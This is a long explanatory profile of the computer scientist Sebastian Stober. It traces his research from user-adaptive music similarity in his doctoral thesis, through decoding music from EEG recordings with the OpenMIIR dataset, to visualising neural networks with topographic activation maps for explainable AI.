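# Sebastian Stober: From Music Information Retrieval to a Chair in Artificial Intelligence at Magdeburg

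## Who is Sebastian Stober, and what was his doctorate about?

Sebastian Stober is a German computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg. His research combines machine learning with music and brain research. According to *Sebastian Stober*, a speaker profile from the picture agency association CEPIC, he studied computer science at Magdeburg until 2005 and received his doctorate there in 2011. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Brain and Mind Institute in London, Ontario, from 2013 to 2015, before leading a laboratory at the University of Potsdam. He took up the Magdeburg chair in the winter semester of 2018/19, according to Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Where machines learn to think*. Since 2024 he has also been involved in the dispute over copyright and generative AI, through a study with the law professor Tim W. Dornis.

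Much of his work since the doctorate uses neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, usually arranged in layers. Training a network means running it on examples and changing those numbers a little at a time until its outputs come close to the right ones.

Stober's doctoral research was in music information retrieval (MIR), the field that builds methods for searching, comparing and organising music by computer. Typical tasks are finding a recording from a hummed tune, sorting songs by genre and recommending new music to a listener. Musicologists were using the term in the 1960s, but MIR became a discipline only in the late 1990s, when digital music became plentiful and storage and computing power became cheap.

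### A project about the individual listener

Stober wrote his thesis, *Adaptive Methods for User-Centered Organization of Music Collections* (2011), in the Magdeburg research group of Andreas Nürnberger, who supervised it. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the research as a project called AUCOMA (Adaptive User-Centered Organization of Music Archives). The thesis addressed a common problem at the time, which was that people had hard drives full of music and had forgotten about much of it. Software could structure a collection automatically, but it rarely learned from the collection's owner.

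Stober saw this as a serious gap for music, because people compare songs in different ways. A musician may listen for harmony or a particular instrument, while someone else notices the overall mood, and a third person cares mostly about the lyrics, if they are in a language that person understands. Similarity also depends on the task. Someone looking for cover versions of a song wants the lyrics to match but may not mind if the sound is quite different. There is therefore no single correct measure of how similar two songs are, and a program that arranges a music collection by similarity needs some way to approximate the judgment of the collection's owner.

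### Distance as a weighted sum

The method starts from facets, which are aspects in which a program can compare two pieces of music, such as timbre, harmony or lyrics. Each facet has its own distance measure. In one of Stober's datasets, the distance in loudness is the difference in decibels, the distance in key depends only on whether the two keys match, and the distance in timbre comes from comparing two lists of twelve numbers. To keep facets with large numbers from outweighing the rest, Stober divides each facet's distances by their mean, so that every facet has an average distance of 1.

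The overall distance between two pieces a and b is then a weighted sum:

d(a,b) = Σ w_i δ_i(a,b)

Here δ_i(a,b) is the distance on facet i, and w_i is that facet's weight. The weights must be non-negative and add up to the number of facets, so if they are equal, each is 1. The facet distances stay fixed, and only the weights are personalized.

A listener could set the weights by hand, but Stober expected most people to find this very difficult, and some may not know their own preferences. The second part of the method therefore infers the weights from people's actions. It reduces every action to relative distance constraints, each of which requires one item, a, to be closer to a reference item, s, than another item, b, is: d(s,a) < d(s,b). Such comparisons are much easier to make than absolute judgements, such as putting a number on the distance between two songs.

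Many weightings usually satisfy a given set of constraints. For interactive use, Stober prefers the one closest to the current weights. The program minimises the sum of the squared changes, Σ (w_i − w_i(old))², subject to the constraints and the two rules about weights. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which solvers already existed. Small changes are preferable because the same weights apply to every pair of songs in the collection, so a large change could rearrange the whole display after a single correction.

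A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are two facets, and the distances from song s are (1.2, 0.4) for song a and (0.8, 0.6) for song b. With both weights at 1, song a lies at distance 1.6 and song b at 1.4, so the program treats b as the closer one. The user disagrees and says that a is closer. The new weights must satisfy

1.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ < 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂,

which simplifies to w₂ > 2w₁. Since the two weights add up to 2, the first has to fall just below 2/3 and the second has to rise just above 4/3. At exactly 2/3 and 4/3 the two songs would tie at about 1.33. With 0.66 and 1.34, song a comes out at 1.328 and song b at 1.332, and the user's judgement holds. One remark about two songs has made the second facet count for twice as much as the first, everywhere in the collection.

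In a working program, one user action produces many constraints. If a user moves the seventh song in a list of the ten most similar songs up to third place, the program derives five constraints. The song should be closer to the reference song than each of the four songs it overtook, and further away than the song now in second place. If people change their minds, or judge by something that no facet measures, no weighting can satisfy every constraint, and the original quadratic program has no solution. Stober also worked out versions that penalize violations instead of forbidding them, and used other learning algorithms where he expected conflicts.

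### Folk songs, the Beatles and a drawer of photographs

The first application was to experts' classification of folk songs rather than to personal taste. Folk-song researchers at the Meertens Institute in the Netherlands sort variants of a song into "melody norms", classes that reflect both musical resemblance and historical descent. With Korinna Bade and Jörg Garbers, Stober asked whether learned weights could reproduce this sorting. They had 360 tunes in 26 classes, and used 14 existing measures of melodic distance or similarity as the facets. They derived the constraints from the classification, on the principle that a tune should be closer to any tune in its own class than to a tune in another.

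The hardest version of the test simulated a class that the system had never seen. The researchers withheld every tune related to the query while learning the weights, then ranked the whole database and checked which class came first. One set of weights for all tunes put the right class first with a precision of 0.973, compared with 0.936 for the baseline, a single measure called rawEd. But relearning the weights for each query took so long that the researchers used only 78 of the 360 tunes as queries, so the difference amounts to about three tunes. The baseline did better than the learned weights further down the rankings.

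The case for learning weights over using a good fixed measure is also weaker than it appears from the headline numbers, because the published comparison for unseen classes leaves out opti1, another ready-made measure. When the classes were known, opti1 scored the same as the learned overall weights (0.961). The experiment does clearly show the danger of learning weights that are too specific. Weights fitted to individual tunes scored highest on known classes, at 0.983, but fell to 0.910 on unseen classes, below the baseline.

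In *Towards User-Adaptive Structuring and Organization of Music Collections*, Stober and Nürnberger (2010) applied the method to an ordinary listener's problem, organising a music collection. Their prototype, BeatlesExplorer, holds 282 Beatles songs and describes them with about 20 facets covering sound, harmony, lyrics and production. It lays the songs out on a grid of hexagonal cells with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items near one another. Each cell works like a folder, and a user who finds a song in the wrong cell can drag it to a better one. The program then adjusts the weights to bring the song closer to the typical content of its new cell than to that of any other, and reassigns all the songs.

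Stober and Nürnberger ran the evaluation with simulated users instead of real listeners. Each simulated user had a hidden, random set of weights and corrected whatever disagreed with them. In the most difficult condition, the user gave weight to only one facet, and about 10% of the ten nearest songs were correct at the start. Dragging songs between cells fixed the layout in a few steps. It did not recover the full similarity measure, because quite different weights can produce the same layout, and once every song was in the correct cell there was nothing left to drag. Correcting top-ten lists took many more steps but gave better lists. Stober concluded that it makes sense for a user to drag songs first and then fine-tune with the lists.

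These results depend on the assumption behind the artificial users, that a person's sense of similarity is a weighted sum of these facets. The simulation shows that the program can find the weights if the assumption is true, but it cannot test the assumption.

MusicGalaxy, the second prototype, shows a collection as a field of stars, with similar tracks close together. Because the facets span many more than two dimensions, any flat map will put some dissimilar tracks side by side and some similar ones far apart. The second error is worse, because a user exploring one region may never see the tracks that belong there. Stober left the map unchanged and added a lens. When the user magnifies a region, the program finds the nearest neighbours of the track at the centre and opens smaller lenses wherever they lie on the map.

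Stober and Christian Hentschel tested the lens with 30 graduate or postgraduate students, using photographs instead of music because a person can judge a photograph at a glance but has to listen to a song, and because nobody in the study would know the pictures beforehand. The participants had to find images for given topics, such as owls or lizards, in collections of 350 photographs. They tended to rate the lens as more helpful than ordinary panning and zooming and about as easy to use. In the final round, where both methods were available, they marked 914 images. About 44% of these were under the secondary lenses when marked, and fewer than 10% were outside all the lenses.

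But the image features were too crude for the task. Of the 264 photographs that belonged to a topic, only 61 had another photograph of the same topic among their five nearest neighbours. So whenever the program looked up a photograph with a topic, Stober and Hentschel had it add the two most similar images from that topic to the results. They also switched off the controls for changing facet weights. The study is decent evidence that people will use such lenses when the lenses show something relevant, but no evidence that the similarity measure would find relevant songs by itself.

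In a follow-up experiment, Stober did have the program adjust the weights, using labels that users had given to photographs. It then retrieved more relevant neighbours, but he had to split one of its three original facets, a colour histogram, into 64 parts to give it enough to adjust. Sophie Stellmach built and evaluated, almost entirely by herself, a version of the interface in which the lens follows the user's eyes. The user confirms each action with a keyboard or a hand-held touch device, so a stray glance has no effect. Six people tried the touch device, too few to give much more than first impressions.

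### What listeners would let a player record

Dragging songs around takes effort, so Stober considered whether a music player could learn from ordinary listening instead. He wanted to replace the usual genres with personal ones based on a listener's habits, such as music for cooking or for working late. To learn these, a player would have to record what a person listened to, when, and in what circumstances. In 2009 he and his colleagues therefore asked 461 people what they would allow a player to log. Of these, 156 filled in a paper form at the CeBIT computer fair in Germany and 305 answered online. The question assumed that the user could pause the logging at any time.

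| What the player would log | Yes | Only on my device | Only anonymised | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data about the music played | 158 | 167 | 103 | 11 | 21 |
| Light in the room | 66 | 94 | 90 | 70 | 141 |
| Keyboard and mouse activity | 49 | 86 | 76 | 75 | 175 |
| Bodily signals | 22 | 80 | 71 | 54 | 234 |
| Location by GPS | 18 | 61 | 76 | 50 | 256 |

Nearly everyone would accept a log of the music itself under some condition, but only about a third would accept it unconditionally. More than half refused to have their location recorded. Stober had expected people to be more willing to share several of these kinds of data. He was surprised that fewer than 15% agreed unconditionally to something as harmless as recording the light level, and that participants under 20 were among the more reluctant. People who used many online services were more willing than those who used few.

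The sample was far from representative. Seventy per cent of the participants lived in Germany, and the researchers recruited at a technology fair, at their own university and through MIR mailing lists. If anything, this should have favoured people who liked the idea, which makes the participants' reluctance more telling. In their comments, some doubted that such data would improve anything, and others feared that an "intelligent" player would patronise them and take away their choice of music. Stober therefore made it a design rule that users must control what the program records about them, and whether and how it uses the record.

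### Why the weights stayed simple

The same concern for control explains why Stober used a weighted sum to model music similarity, although other researchers were already using more powerful methods. Brian McFee and Gert Lanckriet, for example, also learned from relative comparisons, but they used non-linear transformations to map the features into a new space and measured distances there. Such a model can capture relations between features that a weighted sum misses. Stober acknowledged this but objected that a user can neither understand the result nor correct it by hand. With a weighted sum, each weight can have its own slider, so a user who sees that the program has given lyrics too much weight can turn it down.

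The thesis's best indication of how much this reduces accuracy comes from an experiment on Magnatagatune, a public dataset. Players of an online game had heard three clips at a time and picked the one most unlike the others, giving 7,650 judgements on 533 triples. Each judgement yields two constraints. The players disagreed so much that removing the pairs of constraints that directly contradicted each other cut 1,598 distinct constraints to 860. This tends to support Stober's starting point, that one measure will not suit everybody.

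After further filtering, 674 constraints remained that were logically consistent with each other, but no weighting of the 110 facets could satisfy them all. The best valid solution violated slightly fewer than 150, or more than a fifth. Stober offered two possible reasons, which the experiment cannot separate: the players may have heard things that no facet captured, or the weighted sum may be too simple a model of how people judge similarity.

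One algorithm performed noticeably better than the rest, but Stober rejected it, calling it the "disqualified winner". It gained its advantage partly by making some weights negative. A negative weight on a facet would mean that two songs become more alike the more they differ in it, which makes no sense to a person looking at a slider.

Stober acknowledged that a weighted sum treats the facets as if they were unrelated, when in music they often overlap. The choice of instruments, for instance, also affects the timbre of a recording. Measures that account for such correlations existed, but they were much harder to understand and adjust. At the end of the thesis, he left open whether a measure could allow for related facets while still requiring users to set only one number for each.

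## How did he move from music collections to brain recordings?

Stober finished his doctorate in 2011 and took up a fellowship in Canada in 2013. It is unclear what post he held in between, because the biographies from CEPIC and Invest in Saxony-Anhalt don't cover those years. He had already become interested in brain activity before the fellowship. The idea of retrieving musical information from the brain first came up in 2012 at the "Unconference", an open session at the annual conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), as Stober recalled in *Toward Studying Music Cognition with Information Retrieval Techniques* (2017).

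In 2007, Stober had co-written a paper on the search for hummed tunes. He and a co-author extended the idea to imagined tunes and called it music imagery information retrieval. If a program could recognise a tune from the brain activity of someone imagining it, that person would not need to make a sound.

From 2013 to 2015, Stober worked with brain recordings at the Brain and Mind Institute of the University of Western Ontario, on a fellowship from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). His collaborators included the neuroscientists Jessica Grahn and Adrian Owen, as well as Avital Sternin and Daniel Cameron.

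Stober, Cameron and Grahn began with rhythms instead of songs. In two studies from 2014, they trained neural networks on brain recordings of people listening to rhythms, in one study to tell East African rhythms from Western ones and in the other to recognise individual rhythms. In *Deep Feature Learning for EEG Recordings*, Stober, Sternin and colleagues (2015) described the accuracy as promising but the learned features as hard to interpret. Stober had made much the same objection in his thesis to the more powerful similarity measures.

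### Why EEG is hard to learn from

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Its timing is accurate to within milliseconds, but the skull blurs the signal, making it hard to tell where in the brain the activity comes from. The electrodes also pick up interference from power lines, muscle movements, blinks and brain activity unrelated to the experiment. Stober compared the problem to following one speaker at a crowded party from the next room, through a thick wall.

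Neural networks usually need a lot of training data to handle noise. EEG data is scarce because recording it takes special equipment and considerable effort, and in 2015 laboratories rarely shared it. Each training example is also very large, since ten seconds of recording from 64 electrodes at 100 measurements a second produces 64,000 numbers. With few examples of that size, a network can easily learn accidental details that do not recur in new recordings. Pooling several people's data only partly helps, because their anatomy differs and the electrodes are never in exactly the same places.

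Neuroscientists traditionally deal with the noise by averaging. They repeat an event many times, cut out the stretch of EEG around each repetition, line up the stretches and take the mean. Suppose that stretch i is

x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t),

where s(t) is the brain's response, the same every time, and n_i(t) is noise that differs every time. The mean of N stretches is then s(t) plus the mean of the noise. If the noise is independent from one repetition to the next, its typical size shrinks by a factor of √N. Averaging 25 repetitions therefore cuts it to a fifth and leaves the response at full size. Neuroscientists call the result an event-related potential (ERP).

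Averaging works only if the response comes at the same delay after every event. Otherwise, it blurs the response. It also suits a laboratory better than a search program, which would usually have only one recording of someone thinking of a tune.

### The OpenMIIR recordings

In 2015 Stober, Sternin, Owen and Grahn released OpenMIIR, a public-domain dataset intended to let MIR researchers try their methods on brain activity without owning any EEG equipment. Ten people heard and imagined 12 fragments of well-known music, each 7 to 16 seconds long. Four fragments were songs with lyrics, such as "Jingle Bells". Another four were recordings of the same songs without singing, at matching tempos, and the rest were instrumental pieces such as the "Imperial March" from *Star Wars*. The researchers recorded 64 EEG channels at 512 measurements a second, under four conditions:

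1. The participant heard the fragment after clicks that gave the tempo.
2. The participant imagined it after the same clicks.
3. The participant imagined it without clicks.
4. The participant imagined it without clicks and gave feedback afterwards.

Each participant went through all 12 fragments five times, which makes 60 trials per condition. The researchers removed blink traces from the signal and excluded one participant from their experiments because coughing had disturbed many of the trials. That left 540 listening trials, which add up to 63 minutes when cut to the length of the shortest fragment.

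### Learning from pairs and triplets

The 2015 paper proposed several ways to train networks on so little data. These methods start from the auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a smaller internal representation. The compression forces the network to keep what matters most for reproducing the input. With EEG, that includes much of the noise, because an ordinary auto-encoder has no information about which parts of the signal relate to the music.

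In cross-trial encoding, the network receives one trial and has to reproduce a different trial of the same fragment. Features peculiar to the first recording don't help, so training favours what the two trials share. Pairing also increases the number of training examples, from 432 single trials to 1,296 pairs within the same person, or 15,120 if the second trial can come from anyone.

Pairing trials across people brings back the problem of individual differences, which Stober and colleagues addressed with "hydra-nets". A hydra-net has a separate version of certain layers for each person and can share the rest. If the input comes from one participant and the target from another, the network encodes with the first participant's weights and decodes with the second's. The researchers first trained one filter on data from all participants, then adapted a copy to each person.

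Cross-trial encoding still has a weakness, which is that a feature can be stable across recordings of one fragment and equally present in recordings of all the others. Similarity-constraint encoding therefore uses three trials at a time: a reference trial a, another trial b of the same fragment, and a trial c of a different fragment. The same encoder processes all three, and training adjusts it to satisfy

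sim(a,b) > sim(a,c).

The similarity is a dot product, which multiplies the two encoded signals value by value and adds the results. Requiring only that a and b be similar would not be enough, because the encoder could turn every recording into the same signal. Each of the 432 training trials has 3 possible partners and 44 trials of other fragments to compare with, all from the same person, which gives 57,024 triplets.

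This is the same kind of comparison as the relative distance constraints in Stober's thesis, but it comes from the labels on the recordings instead of a user's actions. Stober made the connection himself in 2017, citing his own MIR work among the earlier uses of such constraints. He credited the formal definition to a 2004 paper by Schultz and Joachims.

Like the thesis, the encoder uses a weighted sum. In its simplest form, it weights each of the 64 channels, adds them into a single signal, and passes that signal through a fixed curve. But the thesis combined ready-made facets, and their weights could not be negative. The EEG filter can use negative weights to subtract the signal at one part of the scalp from the signal at another, and its output is a new feature for a second program to classify.

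### Thirty right answers out of 108

The researchers tested the methods by using them to identify which of the 12 fragments a person was hearing. They set aside one of the five blocks from each of the nine participants, 108 trials in all. Random guessing would get 9 of these right on average, or 8.3%.

They tried each set of features with a simple linear classifier and with a neural network. They trained nine versions of the network, each time using a different participant's trials to choose the best model. They then either averaged the weights of the nine versions or combined their predictions by vote.

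| Features | Linear classifier | Network, averaged | Network, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG, 64 Hz | 14.8% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| Raw EEG, 512 Hz | 14.8% | 18.5% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, shared filters | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder, individual filters | 19.4% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Cross-trial, 1 filter, 1 sample wide | 16.7% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Cross-trial, 1 filter, 3 samples wide | 23.1% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
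| Cross-trial, 4 filters, 1 sample wide | 20.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Similarity-constraint, 64 Hz, 1 sample wide | 20.4% | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Similarity-constraint, 64 Hz, 3 samples wide | 24.1% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Similarity-constraint, 512 Hz, 1 sample wide | 22.2% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Similarity-constraint, 512 Hz, 3 samples wide | 23.1% | 27.8% | 26.9% |

All the networks scored significantly above chance, so the recordings contain information that distinguishes the fragments. The evidence for the new training methods is weaker. The best score, 27.8%, is 30 trials out of 108, and the vote of networks trained on raw EEG got 29. With similarity-constraint encoding, the linear classifier improved from 16 correct trials to 26, which was significant at the 5% level. The averaged network at 512 Hz improved from 20 to 30, which just missed that level (p = 0.061). With this many comparisons on 108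 trials, these results are only encouraging signs. The test trials also came from the same nine people as the training trials, so the scores don't show how well the method would work for a new listener.

Training a simple filter in advance also cut the search for good network settings from over a week to a few hours. Stober and colleagues expected similarity-constraint encoding to work better with a hydra-net, but their software was too slow to try the combination on the real recordings. They tried it only on artificial data, where it found the right channel for each simulated person.

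### Three experiments, with mixed results

By 2017 Stober was in Potsdam, and the paper in which he recalled the ISMIR session also reviewed his and others' results from OpenMIIR. In the first experiment, he, Sternin and others tried to find the music's tempo in the EEG recordings of five participants. They averaged the EEG over many bars of a fragment and compared the result with copies of itself shifted in time. If the signal repeats with every bar, the match peaks at a shift of one bar. They often found this peak, and it was more distinct for heard music than for imagined music.

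For single trials, they slid a 2.5-second window along the recording and combined the resulting tempo estimates. The average error ranged from about 7 to nearly 13 beats per minute, depending on the participant and the condition, even though they also accepted half or double the correct tempo.

The second experiment failed. Stober tried to reconstruct the envelope of the music, the curve of its loudness over time, with a method that O'Sullivan and colleagues had developed for speech. They had used it to tell which of two simultaneous audiobooks a person was following, and were right in 89% of one-minute trials. With OpenMIIR, the correlation between the reconstructed and real envelopes averaged only 0.11, and small changes in the settings produced very different results. Emphasising the singing with an "inverse karaoke" filter from the 2007 paper on humming did not help. Stober suspected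 that the trials were too short and that music, unlike speech, has too few gaps.

Similarity-constraint encoding did best, this time on a stricter test. Stober trained the programs on eight participants and tested them on the ninth, rotating until each of the 540 listening trials had been tested once. He also had the programs identify each fragment's group (songs with lyrics, songs without lyrics, or instrumentals) and whether it was in 3/4 or 4/4 time. The scores below are for the linear classifier.

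| Input to the classifier | Fragment (12) | Group (3) | Metre (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8.33% | 33.33% | 50.00% |
| Raw EEG | 18.52% | 40.37% | 62.04% |
| Plain average of all channels | 12.41% | 38.70% | 58.52% |
| Encoder trained on fragments | 27.59% | 48.89% | 69.44% |
| Encoder trained on groups | – | 35.37% | – |
| Encoder trained on metre | – | – | 60.19% |

The encoder trained on fragments classified 149 of the 540 trials correctly, compared with 100 for raw EEG. This result is much more reliable than the one from 2015 because the test set is five times as large and every trial comes from someone whose recordings were not used in training. But the encoders trained directly on groups or metre did worse than raw EEG. Stober thought a single layer was probably too simple to learn what the fragments in such broad classes have in common.

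He also considered whether the classifier might be relying on something irrelevant to the music. Its most systematic mistake was to confuse a song with the version without lyrics at the same tempo, and similarity ratings of the fragments by eight people showed the same pattern. The encoder's output also often peaked on the first beat of a bar. This suggests that the classifier was using something musical, perhaps mostly the beat. Nobody could explain why the classifier's learned patterns peaked at the start of the third bar for almost every fragment, and Stober left that question to specialists in music cognition.

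Imagined music, the original goal, gave no significant results. Stober's best guess was that timing was the cause, because people imagining a tune drift from its tempo and the method needs trials that line up closely. He and his colleagues had deliberately left out a metronome during imagination to keep its sound out of the brain recordings, but he came to think this was the wrong choice. For a second dataset, he planned steady clicks, equal tempos, fragments of equal length and fewer conditions, so that each person could repeat each fragment more often.

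Some of the work was meant to involve other researchers. Stober's GitHub account, sstober, holds code for the experiments and for a 2016 ISMIR tutorial on decoding EEG.

### Decoding music from EEG today

Accuracies have risen a great deal since then. In *Expectation and Acoustic Neural Network Representations Enhance Music Identification from Brain Activity*, Noguchi, Akama and colleagues (2026) identified which of 10 songs a person was hearing from three seconds of EEG with 88.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They first trained their networks to predict, from the EEG, how other neural networks represent the same music. One set of targets described the sound, another how surprising the music was, and a third how uncertain its continuation was. The 88.7% comes from combining three networks, one for each set of targets.

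Networks without this preparation already averaged 82.3%, so the preparation explains little of the gap between these scores and those on OpenMIIR. Much of the gap probably comes from the recordings. Noguchi and colleagues used a dataset in which 20 people listened to full-length songs, which gives far more data per piece than five repeats of a short fragment. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

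EEG can also be turned back into sound. In *EEG2Mel*, Ramirez-Aristizabal and Kello (2022) reconstructed music well enough for new listeners to match it to the original 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They tested their networks on unseen passages but not on unseen people, and noted that responses in one of their datasets, which Noguchi and colleagues later used, correlate only weakly between participants. Stober's 2017 test was harder in that respect because it used unseen people.

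Researchers have since decoded imagined music too. In a 2021 dataset, 21 expert musicians heard or imagined four Bach chorales while a metronome vibrated against one ankle. The vibration solves the problem Stober had run into because it sets the timing without making a sound.

Uppal, Cellier and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery*, reanalyzed these recordings and found that they could identify the chorale from blinks alone. They examined eight of the musicians and dropped two who blinked too little. Among the other six, the highest accuracy was 47.7% for one musician hearing the music and 56.8% for another imagining it, compared with about 25% by chance. The musicians were reading from a score, which may well affect when people blink. Stober and his colleagues had removed blinks from their data, but high accuracy alone still does not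 prove that a program has decoded the brain's response to music.

### The group in Potsdam

In early 2016 Stober advertised for a doctoral student to join the "newly established" Machine Learning in Cognitive Science group at the University of Potsdam (*PhD position in Machine Learning in Cognitive Science*). The group wanted to improve the cognitive abilities of machines and make them easier to interact with, for instance through EEG or eye tracking. It was part of the university's Research Focus Cognitive Sciences, where psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and movement scientists worked together.

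The available sources don't settle whether Stober's post was formally a junior professorship, a fixed-term professorship for early-career researchers. CEPIC calls him "head" of the laboratory, and he signed the job notice "Dr.-Ing.", the German doctorate in engineering, with no professorial title. After he had left, Schlangen (2019), in *Position*, advertised a post at Potsdam with nearly the same name as the group. The post was for a "Junior Research Group Leader" on the pay scale for public employees, with funding for one doctoral student. An undated advert, the University of Potsdam's *junior research group leader machine learning in the cognitive sciences*, describes a similar post and lists music processing among the possible subjects. These adverts make it more likely that Stober was a research group leader than a junior professor, but neither names him.

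The group also worked on speech recognition, again with limited data. Ilia Kurenkov, Andreas Krug, Jens Johannsmeier and Stober worked with two researchers from the Hasso Plattner Institute, also in Potsdam, to adapt an English speech recogniser to German. In *Transfer Learning for Speech Recognition on a Budget*, Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues (2017) took an 11-layer network trained on about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks and trained it further on up to 383 hours of German. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on German from scratch.

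After 103 hours of training, the adapted network got 15.05% of letters and 42.49% of words wrong, compared with 22.78% and 58.36% for the one trained from scratch. Its word error rate was still far too high for practical use. The researchers' English network did no better, getting 43.58% of words wrong on its own test set, and they had not managed to reproduce the published results for its design. But the comparison shows that what a network learns from English can help with German.

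They also tried freezing the lower layers, leaving their weights unchanged and training only the rest. Freezing eight layers roughly halved the memory needed, from more than 10.4 gigabytes to less than 5.5, which matters to a group with a single graphics card. It did not reduce the training error, which was always lowest in the network with no frozen layers. The researchers also compared the weights before and after the adaptation and found that small changes had been enough, especially in the inner layers.

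Krug, a doctoral student in the group, was looking for ways to visualise how AI systems "think", partly with methods from brain research, according to Silbersalz Festival's *Andreas Krug*. In 2017 Krug and Stober adapted the event-related potential to artificial neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) describes a method developed from this work. It averages the activity of a network's artificial neurons over many inputs containing the same speech sound, much as neuroscientists average EEG over many repetitions of the same event.

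## What has his group at Magdeburg worked on since 2018?

Stober's chair at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg (OVGU), the Lehrstuhl für Künstliche Intelligenz, runs the OVGU Artificial Intelligence Lab. The lab is part of the Institute for Intelligent Cooperating Systems in the computer science faculty, where other groups work on swarm robotics, computer networks and high-performance computing. The university's *Forschungsbericht 2025* (2025), the annual report for the institute, lists him among the institute's professors. The lab last updated its home page in March 2026, and Stober published several papers with its members that year.

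His staff page, OVGU Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Stober*, lists courses on deep learning, on explainable and safe AI, and on AI reflection and ethics, as well as a project in which students build prototypes of AI systems.

### What he wanted from AI

In the 2019 profile by Invest in Saxony-Anhalt, Stober called the term "artificial intelligence" misleading. He thought machines could develop their own intelligence, not comparable to that of humans, and he expected more from people and machines learning from each other than from attempts to copy the human mind. One example was an artificial limb that adapts to its wearer while the wearer adapts to it. He hoped to work on such prostheses with the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology, but *Publikationen*, Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's list of his work up to 2024, includes no title about them, so the idea may not have progressed far.

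He also saw dangers. He said people have to know what AI systems have learned in order to understand distortions and malfunctions and avoid "unpleasant surprises". He also said the humanities must be involved, and he wanted conditions for research and development under which the individual still matters.

A year later, he set a higher standard in Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg's *Computer scientists use brain research methods for a better understanding of AI* (2020), saying that safe use of AI makes it "essential to fully understand how it works". This goes well beyond knowing what a system has learned. The OVGU Artificial Intelligence Lab has since described a more modest goal in *Explainable AI*, last changed in June 2025. It wants explanations that non-experts can understand and that are still faithful to the system. His later work otherwise fits what he said in 2019, and one of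 his courses is on the ethics of AI.

### CogXAI and the missing head

The 2020 statement accompanied the announcement of CogXAI, short for "Cognitive neuroscience inspired techniques for explainable AI". Researchers in explainable AI look for ways to find out what a trained model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. The German research ministry gave the project over a million euros for three years. Stober's team wanted to find the regions of artificial networks responsible for particular functions, much as researchers use scans to find such regions in the brain. They also hoped to use knowledge of human learning to make networks learn faster, and to spot malfunctions early enough to correct them during training.

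Researchers can use methods from brain research to study artificial networks even if machine intelligence is not comparable to ours. The methods only require a system with many units whose activity can be recorded under different conditions. Artificial networks are much easier to record than brains because a researcher can read out every artificial neuron exactly.

An EEG map shows the scalp from above, with colours marking where activity is high or low, and each electrode has a fixed place on it. The neurons in an ordinary network layer have no fixed places. They can be listed in any order without changing the network's outputs, as long as the connections stay the same.

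*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, the 2019 paper that grew out of the Potsdam work, describes a network that learned an order for its filters during training, under a constraint that favoured placing similar filters next to each other. The method did not work well enough because each feature was still spread over too many regions of the map. When the researchers looked for the input that a given region responds to most, they found no interpretable pattern.

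In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) instead arranged the neurons after training, so the method also works on networks already in use.

It starts by describing how each neuron responds. The researchers sort the inputs into groups, for instance pictures of the digits 0 to 9, and average the neuron's activity over each group, as Krug and Stober had done with speech sounds. They then subtract the neuron's average over all the groups:

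p(g,i) = m(g,i) − (1/G) Σ_h m(h,i)

Here m(g,i) is the mean activity of neuron i for group g, and G is the number of groups. With three groups, a neuron whose mean activity is 5 for zeros, 3 for ones and 1 for twos has the profile +2, 0 and −2. The subtraction removes the activity common to all groups and leaves the differences between them.

The second step places the neurons on a flat surface so that those with similar profiles lie close together. Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways to do this. One was the self-organising map, which Stober had used to arrange Beatles songs, but it split neurons that were active together into several separate regions. The best method overall begins with UMAP, a standard technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping similar items close. It then treats the neurons as particles and spreads them out with a force that depends on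 the distance d between each pair:

f(d) = 1.5/(d + 1)³ − 15e^(−d/2)

A negative value pushes the two apart and a positive value pulls them together. With these numbers, the force changes from pushing to pulling at a distance of about 24. The spreading matters because the program later fills the gaps between neurons with colour. If a few highly active neurons sat beside a large gap, the map would show a large active region, as if most of the layer were active.

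Finally, the program colours each neuron red if its activity for the group is above its average, blue if below and white if equal, and blends the colours into a continuous image. The neurons are in the same places on every group's map, so a person can compare the maps side by side.

To choose among the layouts, the researchers first discarded those that did not look enough like brain maps. They then computed each of the others 100 times and measured how much the image changed when they blurred or shrank it, as well as the number and size of its coloured regions. These are reasonable tests of whether a map is tidy, but they don't measure whether it helps anyone understand a network.

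### Finding mislabelled T-shirts

Krug and colleagues therefore also tested the maps on problems with known answers. They trained a small network with 128 neurons in its hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In the test data, they relabelled 90% of the T-shirts as trousers. The network still classified most of these pictures as T-shirts, which counted as errors under the false labels.

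The researchers split each class into pictures the network had apparently classified correctly and those it had apparently misclassified, and drew a map for each of the 20 groups, using 200 pictures per group. The map for "misclassified trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts. Someone unaware of the relabelling could have concluded from this that the labels were wrong and the network was right.

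In a second test, they put the errors in the training data, relabelling 90% of the handwritten zeros in another dataset as ones. This time the maps for correctly and incorrectly classified zeros looked almost the same. But the same pattern appears when a network can't tell two classes apart, as with the sneakers and ankle boots in the clothing data. So researchers can use the maps to decide where to look, but they still have to check the labels. The errors were also very large, and the researchers knew where they had put them.

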